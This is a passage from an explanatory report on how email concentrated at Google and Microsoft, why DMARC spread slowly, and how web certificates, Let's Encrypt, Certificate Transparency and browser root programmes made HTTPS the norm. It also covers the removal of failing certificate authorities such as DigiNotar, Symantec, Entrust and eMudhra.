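Over the same years, much of the world's email moved to a few companies. A domain's MX record is the DNS entry that names the server where its mail should go. Berezin estimates that 44.6% of popular domains with an MX record ran their own mail server in 2016, and 22.4% in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next named provider, Proofpoint, has 1.9%.

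The direction of this trend is better established than the levels. Berezin identifies providers from the names in MX records, which can mislead. *The state of email infrastructure* notes that a name like mail.example.com is the default at many cheap hosting companies, so it doesn't show that the owner runs a server. Berezin also had to switch lists of popular domains in 2022.

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study that shares some authors with *Forward Pass*, used a better method. It combined DNS records with scans of the mail servers, which recorded how each server identified itself. One company's MX record, for instance, named a server at its own domain, but the scan showed that the server was Google's. Among 93,538 domains that stayed popular from 2017 to 2021, only 11.7% ran their own mail server in 2017 and 7.9% in 2021.

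Google and Microsoft's combined share of that group grew from 34.1% to 39.3%, a little over one percentage point a year. Berezin suggests a faster rate, about two points a year, by comparing the July 2026 figure with one from November 2019. The earlier figure comes from *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (Ruohonen, 2020), which found 24% of domains using one of the two companies. But the domain lists differ, and the 39.3% that Liu and colleagues measured in 2021 is already above Berezin's figure for 2026.

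Liu and colleagues found that the web host GoDaddy handled mail for 29.0% of a random sample of .com domains, which were mostly small sites. This was about twice the combined share of Google and Microsoft.

### How much of this did authentication cause?

The new checks were probably not the main cause of the decline in self-hosting, although each one gives the owner of a small server more to set up and maintain. Self-hosting fell by about a third in the sample that Liu and colleagues followed, but DMARC was rare when their study began, and the study ended more than two years before Google and Yahoo announced the bulk-sender rules.

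Chenard points out that a domain's owner must still publish the DMARC policy even when a provider such as Google runs the mailboxes. A large provider may make this easier. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard found DMARC on 89.4% of domains using Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those using Google Workspace, compared with 58.1% overall. Chenard warns against inferring causation from these figures, and companies that pay for Microsoft 365 may be more likely to employ someone who knows about DMARC.

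Web hosts also lost email customers between 2017 and 2021. GoDaddy's share fell among both popular and random domains. Its customers had no mail server to run, so they must have left for another reason. Price, reliability and the other software that comes with a Google or Microsoft account are all plausible.

Spam probably did more than authentication to make self-hosting unattractive. Liu and colleagues found growing use of companies such as Proofpoint and Mimecast, which filter a customer's incoming mail before passing it on. Filters work better when they have more data to learn from. Kumaran says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, and a family or small firm with its own server has far less data than that.

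The effect of the 2024 and 2025 rules remains uncertain. Berezin found that self-hosting fell by half a percentage point in the thirty days before the July snapshot, faster than the ten-year average of about two points a year, but one month is too short to show a trend. MX records are also poor evidence because they show where a domain receives mail, while the rules apply to mail it sends. For example, a company can receive mail on its own server and pay Amazon to send its newsletters. The records also don't show why an owner moved or how many people decided never to set up a server.

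### Why spam and phishing continued

DMARC addresses forgery of a domain's exact From address (Chenard, 2026, *The State of DMARC 2026*). Criminals can still write from a lookalike domain such as rai1.example or from a stolen account. DMARCguard cites FBI figures of $2.77 billion in losses in 2024 from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as someone such as a supplier or manager.

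Receivers judge authenticated mail largely by the sender's reputation. Gmail users affect that reputation when they report messages as spam. Google tells bulk senders to keep reported spam below 0.1% of messages and never to let it reach 0.3%. If rail.example sends 10,000 messages to Gmail users in a day, 30 complaints would reach the upper limit. A bulk sender above that limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

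Microsoft also tells senders to manage the reputation of their network addresses, and may refuse connections from the changing addresses that internet providers typically assign to homes. Neither company publishes a formula that senders could use to calculate their own reputation. Authentication makes these scores more accurate, because a forger can no longer so easily damage or borrow the railway's reputation, but it doesn't help an honest newcomer who has no reputation yet.

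### Logos as a mark of trust

Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) lets a company display its logo beside its messages. The company must first enforce DMARC, so BIMI gives marketing departments a reason to move beyond a policy of *none*. Gmail also requires the company to buy a certificate for the logo from a certificate authority. According to 2025 slides from Internet Initiative Japan, a network company, Gmail shows the logo with either a Common Mark Certificate or the stricter Verified Mark Certificate, but adds a check mark only with the Verified Mark Certificate.

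DMARCguard found BIMI records on 7.5% of the top 10,000 domains and 0.4% of all 5.5 million. Ana can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing logo, since nearly all honest mail lacks one too. A check mark means that someone examined the company's claim to the logo. She might easily think it means that the message is safe or the company reputable, which nobody has checked.

### The argument over small mail servers

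Google argues that bulk senders with careless setups make it easier for attackers to hide. Kumaran calls the requirements "basic email hygiene", notes that many senders already met most of them, and argues that the requirements benefit everyone who uses email because they rest on open standards. Tuta, an independent mail provider, also supported the changes, calling them long overdue. The 5,000-message threshold exempts most small operators from the stricter rules, but Google permanently classes any sender that reaches it as a bulk sender, so a club that sends one very large mailing remains subject to them.

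Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family use, describes a different problem in a comment on Berezin's article. Gmail usually marks Kamath's mail as spam, and according to Microsoft's Hotmail, the server is on a block list. Kamath has considered moving to a *quarantine* policy but fears it would make delivery worse, and has no time to process the reports that would show whether it was safe. Berezin replies that the change is safer than it feels for ordinary aligned mail, and that free software that takes an evening to set up can read the reports. Berezin also says the block list is probably Microsoft's own. There is a form to request removal, but applicants sometimes receive a canned reply or none.

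The bulk-sender rules don't apply to a server this small, so complying with them wouldn't solve Kamath's problem. Kamath needs someone at Google or Microsoft to reconsider a reputation score. Google's FAQ says only bulk senders who meet all its requirements are eligible for such help, which, read literally, excludes the family server. Microsoft offers support to senders who follow its guidelines and has acknowledged on its support site that some network addresses were being rejected at unusually high rates.

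*Centralization is about Control, not Protocols* (2021) argues that centralization depends on who has control, whatever the protocol's design. Email fits that argument well. Anyone can still set up a server and connect to any other over SMTP, and the authentication standards are free to use. But Google and Microsoft decide whether that server can reach Gmail and Outlook users, and a server that can't reach them is of little use to most people.

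It is much less clear how often they wrongly turn away small servers. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) suggests that large providers' blocking of network addresses may contribute to concentration, but does not measure the effect. Kamath's experience shows that a careful operator can have trouble, and Berezin says that anyone who has tried to start a new server in 2026 will recognise the problem, but neither gives a failure rate. A direct test would send the same authenticated messages from new small servers and from established providers, and compare how many reach the inbox.

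## How do web certificates work, and how did encrypted sites become the norm?

A new website gains acceptance more easily than a new mail server. Its owner can get a free certificate in minutes, and every major browser will then accept the site, however small or unknown it is. A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to a domain name, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority (CA).

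Certificates make HTTPS possible. HTTPS is HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS). Encryption alone wouldn't protect Ana, because she could have a private connection to a thief. Her browser also has to check who is at the other end.

### What the browser checks

When Ana opens rail.example over https, roughly this happens:

1. The browser finds the site's network address in DNS, connects, and sends a fresh random number.
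2. The server sends its certificate, which contains the domain names it covers, the site's public key, start and end dates, and a CA's signature.
3. The browser checks the name and the dates, then follows the signatures upwards. An intermediate CA normally signed the site's certificate, and a root CA signed the intermediate's. The chain has to end at a root on the browser's built-in list.
4. The server uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far, including the browser's random number. The browser verifies this signature with the public key in the certificate.
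5. Both sides encrypt everything that follows with keys they have agreed for this connection.

Anyone can copy the railway's certificate, since the server sends it to every visitor, but a copy is useless at step 4 without the private key. The random number also prevents the kind of replay to which DKIM is vulnerable, because a signature recorded from one connection won't work on another.

If a check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) describes a March 2026 crawl of 26 million active domains, which found about 283,000 with a faulty certificate. Around half had invalid dates and around half had the wrong name. Many of the owners were probably careless, but a browser can't distinguish their mistakes from an attack.

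Each browser maker chooses the CAs on the list in step 3 on behalf of all its users, whereas ARC had no equivalent list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme, which consists of such a list and the rules for staying on it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) reserves decisions to Google's "sole discretion" and requires a CA to offer Chrome users more value than risk. CAs must also follow the Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers write together, but Google can add stricter rules. After Google did so in February 2025, every CA owner on its list acknowledged the new policy and said it intended to comply, according to Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025).

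Google can also move quickly. On 3 December 2026, it gave CAs a little over three months to stop relying on ECDSA P-256, a common type of signing key (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning at any site whose certificate depends on a CA key of that type. The change is part of a shift to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

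### Domain names and legal names

CAs sell or give away three grades of certificate, which differ in what the CA checks before signing:

- A domain-validated (DV) certificate requires only proof of control over the domain.
- An organisation-validated (OV) certificate also requires the CA to verify a legal entity.
- An extended-validation (EV) certificate requires the strictest identity checks.

The encryption is the same for all three. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), using Cloudflare's data from public certificate logs, puts DV at 96.4% of certificates issued in the four weeks to 19 June 2026, with OV making up almost all the rest. For most sites, a valid certificate proves control of the domain but not the owner's legal identity or honesty, and the owner of rai1.example can get one just as easily.

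EV was meant to help with this. Browsers used to show the verified company name in green beside the address, and companies paid for that display. Browsers later dropped it, and *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found EV certificates on only 4,186 of the million most popular sites, down from 15,604 in 2020. EV relied on people to notice the name and to become suspicious when it was missing. Its decline is weaker evidence against verified legal names for agents than for websites, because rail.example's software could read the name on every request.

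### How a CA checks control of a domain automatically

Most DV certificates now come from software that talks to other software, usually through the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) protocol. Suppose rail.example wants a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA:

1. A program on the railway's server creates an account key pair, registers the public key with Let's Encrypt, and orders a certificate for rail.example.
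2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string.
3. The program places a small file at an agreed location on the railway's website, under /.well-known/acme-challenge/. The file contains the random string and a fingerprint of the account's public key.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the contents match, the holder of that account key evidently controls what rail.example serves.
5. The program creates a second key pair for the website and sends Let's Encrypt the public key. Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for it, and the program installs the certificate.

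The program repeats the process before the certificate expires. The railway could put the answer in a DNS record instead of a file, which suits servers the public can't reach. The fingerprint in step 3 stops another Let's Encrypt customer from claiming the railway's file as its own.

This check can't rely on a certificate, because the site may not have one yet. An attacker who diverts traffic between the CA and rail.example, or forges a DNS answer, might get a certificate for the railway's name. Let's Encrypt therefore checks from several places on the internet, and has announced two more, so that an attacker would have to fool it along several routes at once. DNS is still a weakness, and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, says in its annual report that unencrypted queries to the servers that hold domains' records are a particular problem for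 CAs (ISRG, 2025).

### From a minority of pages to nearly all

In early 2015 even a DV certificate usually cost money and had to be installed manually. Comodo and Symantec held about two thirds of the market, according to TechnologyChecker. A bank would pay for a certificate, but a blogger or a small charity had little reason to, even though their readers were exposed to tampering. In *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, Werdmuller recalls that in 2014 the internet provider Comcast was inserting its own code into unencrypted pages on their way to customers.

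Let's Encrypt's first publicly trusted certificate went live on 14 September 2015. Browsers didn't yet have its root on their lists, so an established CA, IdenTrust, signed for it. The service could not have launched without IdenTrust, according to ISRG's *10 Years* (2025). Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016. By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, helped by the website builders Squarespace and Shopify, and by late 2025 it often issued ten million a day.

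Over the same period, https went from a minority of page loads to almost all of them. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of page loads in Chrome used https in 2015 and 95–99% did by about 2020. By November 2016, desktop users were loading more than half of their pages over https (Google, 2016). The share has barely moved since 2020. In TechnologyChecker's analysis of Cloudflare data for the third quarter of 2026, 98.9% of requests from people used https.

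Mozilla's figures, which ISRG uses, are lower. The share in Firefox rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years and then stopped rising, although in the United States it is close to 95%. The starting point is uncertain, since ISRG's director puts it at 39% in Aas (2025), *A Note from our Executive Director*. Some of the remainder comes from office intranets and home devices, which can't easily get public certificates because nobody owns an address such as 192.168.0.1. When Thompson and colleagues excluded private sites, Chrome's share on Linux rose from 84% to nearly 97%. ISRG suspects that intranets matter in Firefox too, but says it knows little about the rest.

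Browsers became stricter as plain http became rarer. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark http pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all http pages. In October 2026 it began asking users for permission before opening a public site without https. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that while http was still common, a label was the strongest warning Google could use without disrupting people's browsing. But the label appeared too late, after the browser had already exposed the user's data. By 2025 http was rare enough for Google to interrupt people with a warning. In its trial of the new warning, the median user saw fewer than one a week.

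### Price, automation, warnings and refusals

Free certificates clearly helped, but they can't explain the whole rise of encrypted sites, because DMARC is also free and has spread much less. A domain owner who enforces DMARC can lose legitimate mail, while a site owner who adds a certificate can keep the http site running until the https version works.

Automation seems at least as important. Helme found that 77% of the certificates on popular sites last 90 days, and hardly anyone would choose to replace those by hand. Automation also let hosting companies switch on https for customers who hadn't asked for it. Registrars' setup wizards have done something similar for DMARC, but they often leave the policy at *none*. A certificate has no such setting, so a site gets the full check even if its owner does nothing. Defaults still matter. In June 2026, 44% of the popular sites that answered Helme's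 crawler used a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, mainly because Cloudflare and Google had turned it on.

The effect of visible warnings is harder to judge. More than half of desktop page loads in Chrome already used https before the first "Not secure" label appeared, so the labels didn't start the rise. DeBlasio and colleagues also cite research showing that users can overlook the labels. The labels may have worked mainly on site owners, who didn't want customers to see them. TechnologyChecker finds some support for the effect of warnings in data on automated traffic, only 88.3% of which used https in the third quarter of 2026. It argues that browsers spent a decade pressing people towards https, while nobody pressed those who wrote old scripts. But those scripts differ from browsers in other ways, and the share of automated traffic using https rose by more than four percentage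 points in a year without any warnings.

The browser's own checks had a further advantage, because they didn't depend on Ana understanding certificates, as EV did, or on each receiver deciding case by case whether to honour the railway's policy, as DMARC did. Browsers are stricter still with some domains, such as .dev, where they refuse to open any address over plain http, so every working .dev site has a certificate.

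These causes overlapped, and their effects can't be separated using the usage figures. The order of events suggests that free, automatic certificates caused most of the steep rise in encryption, and that this made it less risky for browser makers to penalise the sites that were still unencrypted. With agents, the site itself would have to turn away those without a valid signature. A railway that did this would lose customers for as long as most agents didn't sign, so it has the same reason to wait that Google had.

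### Dependence on one non-profit

Let's Encrypt is now the largest CA by every common measure, although the measures disagree on its size:

| What the source counts | Let's Encrypt | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates issued, May–June 2026 (TechnologyChecker) | 54.5% | 13.5% |
| Certificates on popular sites, June 2026 (Helme) | 46% | 31% |
| Websites, November 2026 (W3Techs) | 67.5% | not listed |

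Counting certificates issued favours CAs whose certificates expire quickly, since each renewal counts again. Cloudflare's logs probably also count many certificates more than once. The totals imply that Let's Encrypt issued nearly 90 million a day, far above the ten million it reports. The figure for websites comes from W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026), which appears to classify certificates by their root. It shows Let's Encrypt rising from 9% to 63% during 2024 while IdenTrust fell from 55% to almost nothing. That looks like a change of root rather than a mass migration of websites. Google's certificates are probably included in GlobalSign's 22% for a similar reason.

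ISRG charges nothing for certificates, so it can't exploit its position by raising prices. Its costs are also low. According to The Next Web's *Let's Encrypt has now issued a billion free HTTPS certificates*, in 2020 it had 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million for 192 million websites. That is less than two cents per site. Because ACME is an open standard, a site can often move to another CA by changing a few settings. This will become easier from 15 March 2027, when Google will require every CA on Chrome's list to support automatic issuance and renewal, preferably through ACME.

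A stolen key or serious bug at Let's Encrypt, or a browser maker's decision to stop trusting it, could affect hundreds of millions of sites at once. A short outage would do little harm at present, because sites typically renew their 90-day certificates after about 60 days, which leaves a month to spare. That margin will shrink, because Let's Encrypt plans to move to 45-day certificates over the next two years, and the industry's maximum for all certificate authorities falls to 47 days in 2029. A loss of funding is a slower risk. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, depends on donors and sponsors, and it worries that people will stop supporting a service that works so well they never think about it.

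The alternatives don't remove the concentration either. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, and Google, its main competitor, together account for about 77% of the certificates Helme saw. Google also sets rules for both through Chrome's root programme, and Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* reports that Chrome was a leading sponsor of Let's Encrypt in 2017.

### Public certificates become server-only

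TLS also lets the server ask the visitor for a certificate, and the visitor proves in the same way that it holds the matching private key. This seems to give agents an existing way to identify themselves. The company at courier.example already has a certificate for its website, and its agent could have presented that certificate to rail.example without registration or a new authority.

Root programmes are closing that route. Each certificate has an extended key usage field listing the purposes for which its CA issued it, and Let's Encrypt's certificates used to include both server and client authentication. In February 2025, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) announced that CAs on Chrome's list would have to issue certificates for servers only. Version 1.8 moved the deadline for website certificates from 15 June 2026 to 15 March 2027 but kept the earlier date for new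 intermediate CAs. If Google finds a CA breaking the rule, Chrome will stop trusting new certificates from the root involved 90 days later.

CAs have mostly moved ahead of the deadline. Let's Encrypt ended client authentication on 8 July 2026, citing Chrome's rule in *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025). DigiCert will stop on 1 March 2027, though certificates it has already issued will work until they expire.

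Google's policy exempts client certificates, and Chrome will still pass one to a server that requests it. A CA can issue them under a separate root that isn't on Chrome's list, and in *Removal of the Client Authentication EKU from TLS Server Certificates*, SSL.com advises customers to switch to dedicated client certificates. Let's Encrypt argues that a private CA is better for many of these uses. A private CA works for a company and its suppliers, who can agree on one beforehand, but rail.example and courier.example have never dealt with each other. The railway would need a list of CAs to trust for agents, and whoever compiled a widely used list would have much the same power over operators that browser makers have over CAs.

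An operator can still use its ordinary server certificate indirectly, by publishing its agents' keys on its own website. The certificate lets rail.example verify that the key file came from courier.example.

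## Where did web certificates fail, and who corrected them?

Any trusted CA can issue a certificate for any domain, so every site's protection depends on the least careful CA. Even if courier.example gets its certificate from a careful CA, a thief can try all the others, and most software will accept a false certificate from any of them. eMudhra, an Indian CA, was one of roughly a hundred organisations that every major browser trusted, according to MK in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list*.

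A domain's owner can publish a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it, and since 2017 all public CAs have had to check for one. This prevents some honest mistakes, but an intruder who controls a CA can skip the check.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs how an intruder took over the company. The intruder broke into its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held the servers that issued certificates two weeks later, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

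Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that there could be more. The intruder had full control of all eight CA servers and had tampered with the logs stored on them, so a log without suspicious entries could not rule out misuse.

DigiNotar discovered some of the certificates on 19 July, when an automatic test that had been broken started working again. It revoked those, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in .google.com.

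In August, attackers used that certificate to spy on people in Iran. They probably planted false DNS answers that led Gmail users to a server posing as Google. Many of the victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues traced these checks to 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people, since people can share an address and one person can use several.

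On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Google had built an extra check into Chrome for its own certificates, and the false certificate failed it. Chrome would have accepted a false certificate for rail.example, because the check didn't cover that site.

DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. The loss of trust in its certificates disrupted Dutch public services, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Fox-IT could not examine two of the servers because the tax and customs administration couldn't do without them.

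### Certificate Transparency

The false Google certificate was about seven weeks old before Google learned of it. Certificate Transparency, which Google's engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper described in RFC 6962 in 2013, makes such certificates visible to everyone. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-final version to several public logs, which independent organisations run.
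2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts these promises into the certificate and signs it.
4. The browser refuses the certificate unless it comes with valid promises, usually from at least two logs.
5. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, read the logs and look for certificates nobody ordered.

A log is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't remove or change one without detection. This relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible. The log's software hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left. With four certificates:

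```
h1, h2, h3, h4 = hashes of certificates 1 to 4
h12 = hash(h1, h2)
h34 = hash(h3, h4)
top = hash(h12, h34)
```

The operator signs and publishes the top hash. To prove that the log contains certificate 3, the operator supplies h4 and h12 as an inclusion proof. Anyone can compute h3 from the certificate, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine h12 with h34, and compare the result with the published top hash. An inclusion proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes, because each hash doubles the number of certificates covered and 30 doublings of one come to just over a billion.

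When the log grows to eight certificates, its new top hash is hash(top, h5678), where h5678 covers the four new ones. The operator can prove that the first four are still there, in the same order, by supplying h5678. An operator who had deleted certificate 3 could not prove this to anyone who had kept the old top hash.

Browsers generally accept a log operator's signed promise to record a certificate, without waiting for proof that the log includes it. An operator could break its promise, which is one reason to require promises from two logs. Chrome has required these promises for all new public certificates since 2018, and desktop Firefox has since 2025. The Agent Name Service, a proposed directory of agents, also uses this kind of log.

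None of this prevents a CA from issuing a false certificate, or an attacker from using it before anyone reads the log. Unmitigated Risk's *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?*, a commentary on a later case, points out that the system depends on a dedicated community that watches what CAs issue.

### Who noticed the certificates for 1.1.1.1?

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the network address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its own systems. The company put the certificates in the public logs, but Cloudflare overlooked them for about 18 months.

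Cloudflare was better placed than most companies to notice, because it operates some of the logs and sells a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that this service didn't send alerts for network addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains, because it had too many names and certificates for its staff to review manually.

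Outsiders found the certificates, and someone posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent to its bug programme over the next two days, and began to investigate only after a message to a public mailing list. Microsoft then blocked the certificates within about nine hours, and Fina revoked the last three the following morning. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes of issuing them, which gave its staff several chances to spot the wrong address.

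Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Apple, Google and Mozilla didn't include Fina in their lists of trusted certificate authorities, but Microsoft did. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most DNS software doesn't require certificates to be logged. An attacker posing as 1.1.1.1 could have kept the certificate out of the logs, and that software would still have accepted it.

Attackers can read the logs too. Unmitigated Risk warns that they can look for CAs with a record of mistakes and pick the weakest one that some software still trusts.

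Checking alerts is easier for a small site than it was for Cloudflare. A railway with two domains might receive a few alerts a year, and its staff could check each one, but they have to sign up for the alerts first.

### How browser makers removed failing CAs

In 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest CAs, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec eventually admitted to thousands, mostly for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

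A second investigation, in early 2017, found that Symantec had let outside companies issue certificates in its name without proper supervision. Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected. Symantec replied that only 127 had been wrongly issued and that no one had been harmed. The figures differed partly because Google counted every certificate that Symantec couldn't vouch for. Chrome stopped trusting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. By then Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates.

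Entrust, a certificate authority, lost browsers' trust without a break-in or a known attack. In June 2024 Google cited six years of rule violations and unkept promises to improve. That spring Entrust had been slow to revoke thousands of certificates that lacked a required entry. Chrome and Mozilla refused certificates that Entrust issued after cutoff dates in November 2024, and Entrust arranged to offer its customers certificates from SSL.com instead, as Cloudflare reported. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, called Google's decision firm but said Entrust might regain trust.

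In 2025, Google decided to stop trusting two national CAs, Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* quotes Google's reason as "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year".

On 17 October 2026, a researcher called Wayne reported that eMudhra had generated the private keys of eight intermediate certificate authorities (CAs) with so little randomness that anyone could compute them from the public certificates. As proof, Wayne signed a message with all eight keys. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), an attacker could have impersonated any website since April 2025.

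Certificate Transparency limited the danger. Its logs contained no certificates from these intermediates, so browsers that require logging would have rejected a forged one. Many other programs don't require logging, and nobody knows whether attackers exploited them.

Earlier, in June 2025, another CA, Sectigo, had pointed out invalid signatures on revocation lists for six of eMudhra's intermediates. eMudhra explained on Bugzilla (2025), Mozilla's public incident tracker, that it had used the wrong key configuration. It is unclear whether the two faults had a common cause.

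eMudhra told the Indian news agency IANS that it had revoked the affected intermediates within 14 hours. On 22 October it announced that it would leave the business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Its chairman said it had handled the incident diligently. Google was not satisfied. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) complained that eMudhra had not shown that the risk ended with the eight weak keys, and set 16 November as the last day for new certificates under its remaining root.

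Google's suspicion had some basis. According to a summary by the anoni.net community, *The eMudhra incident report* (2026), eMudhra reported on 10 November that it had created eight more keys at the same ceremony. These were not weak, but like the others they had passed through an ordinary computer's memory, outside the secure hardware meant to hold them. eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own rules, and revoked the intermediate certificates for those keys as well.

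| CA | Google's public notice | Cut-off in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | August 2011 | Within days, for all certificates |
| Symantec | March 2017 | April and October 2018, in two stages |
| Entrust | June 2024 | New certificates after 11 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | May 2025 | New certificates after 31 July 2025 |
| eMudhra | October 2026 | Weak keys at once, other new certificates after 16 November 2026 |

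Browsers gave Symantec about a year and a half before removing it, partly because so many sites used its certificates that a sudden removal would have broken much of the web. More recent removals have done less damage because they apply only to new certificates, and old ones remain valid until they expire.

Customers still bore the consequences of their CA's mistakes. After the first eMudhra block, a large group of American customers moved about 30,800 certificates to eMudhra's other root, which lost its trust weeks later too. InCommon, probably the same group, provides certificates to US universities and asked them to replace affected certificates by the end of 16 November. Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) also links to complaints that two Indian government websites no longer loaded.

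### To whom do the browser makers answer?

Browser makers could discipline certificate authorities (CAs) because a CA dropped from even one major browser's list could sell few certificates. The CA's customers could get certificates elsewhere, so the browser that dropped it lost few users. No one in email has comparable power over the largest providers, because a mail server that refused everything from Gmail would mostly hurt its own users.

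Browser makers can also force changes on CAs that have done nothing wrong. From September 2027, Google will allow each CA only two active website roots in Chrome, so DigiCert has begun moving all its customers to new roots.

Much of the process is public. When eMudhra applied to join Mozilla's list in 2018, it cited its work for India's tax department and army as evidence that it deserved trust, and anyone can still read the discussion. Researchers such as Wayne can file evidence in Mozilla's tracker and question the CA there. Google also consults CAs, and its *Moving Forward, Together* describes how their comments influenced the limit on how long a root may stay in Chrome.

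A CA that objects to its removal has no independent body to appeal to. Google also runs a CA, so it is judging its competitors. The removals so far rest on published evidence, and Mozilla reached similar conclusions about Symantec, Entrust and eMudhra. That makes favouritism an unlikely explanation, though it wouldn't stop Google from favouring its own CA in future.

The European Union has challenged this arrangement. Under Article 45 of its revised eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2024, browsers must recognise "qualified" website certificates and display the owner's verified identity. Government-supervised CAs issue these certificates. Supporters wanted people to see who ran a website, and did not want a few mostly American companies to decide which European CAs to trust.

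In late 2023 several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against the draft. They feared that a government could use a CA it controlled to intercept traffic, as the attackers in Iran had done with DigiNotar's certificates, and that browsers would be unable to remove that CA. The final text addresses part of this objection in a recital that leaves browser makers free to choose how they authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. A browser can therefore use an ordinary certificate for the connection and treat the qualified one as a separate statement of who owns the site.

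The text still restricts browser makers, which can take precautionary measures against a qualified certificate only if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity, and must report them to the authorities. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the CA's qualified status in place, it asks the browser makers to end the measures.

DigiNotar's breach would have met that test, but the case doesn't inspire confidence in supervisors. DigiNotar was registered to issue qualified certificates for signatures, and the Dutch regulator ended its registration only on 14 September 2011, more than two weeks after Google learned of the attack. Google acted against Entrust because of years of poor conduct, not a breach, and it is doubtful whether that would count as a substantiated concern about particular certificates. The researchers' fear of interception now seems less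 pressing than this loss of the power to remove a CA before a disaster.

### Why revocation rarely worked

Removing a CA is rare. Far more often, a site loses control of a private key and its CA needs to revoke that site's certificate before it expires. Traditionally, CAs publish lists of revoked certificates, which can be large and hours or days out of date, and may also answer queries about single certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the system that recorded the victims in Iran.

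OCSP slows down page loading and reveals to the CA which sites people visit. Worse, if no answer comes, most browsers treat the certificate as valid, because otherwise a fault at one CA would make all its customers' sites unreachable. An attacker who can intercept Ana's connection to rail.example can usually block the OCSP answer too. In 2012 Langley, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". In the Iranian attack the queries did get through, but DigiNotar hadn't revoked the certificate, so the answers didn't help.

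The largest test came in April 2014 with Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. Owners of vulnerable sites needed to install a fixed version, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) tracked the certificates of the million most popular sites. Three weeks after the announcement, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced, and more than 87% had not been revoked.

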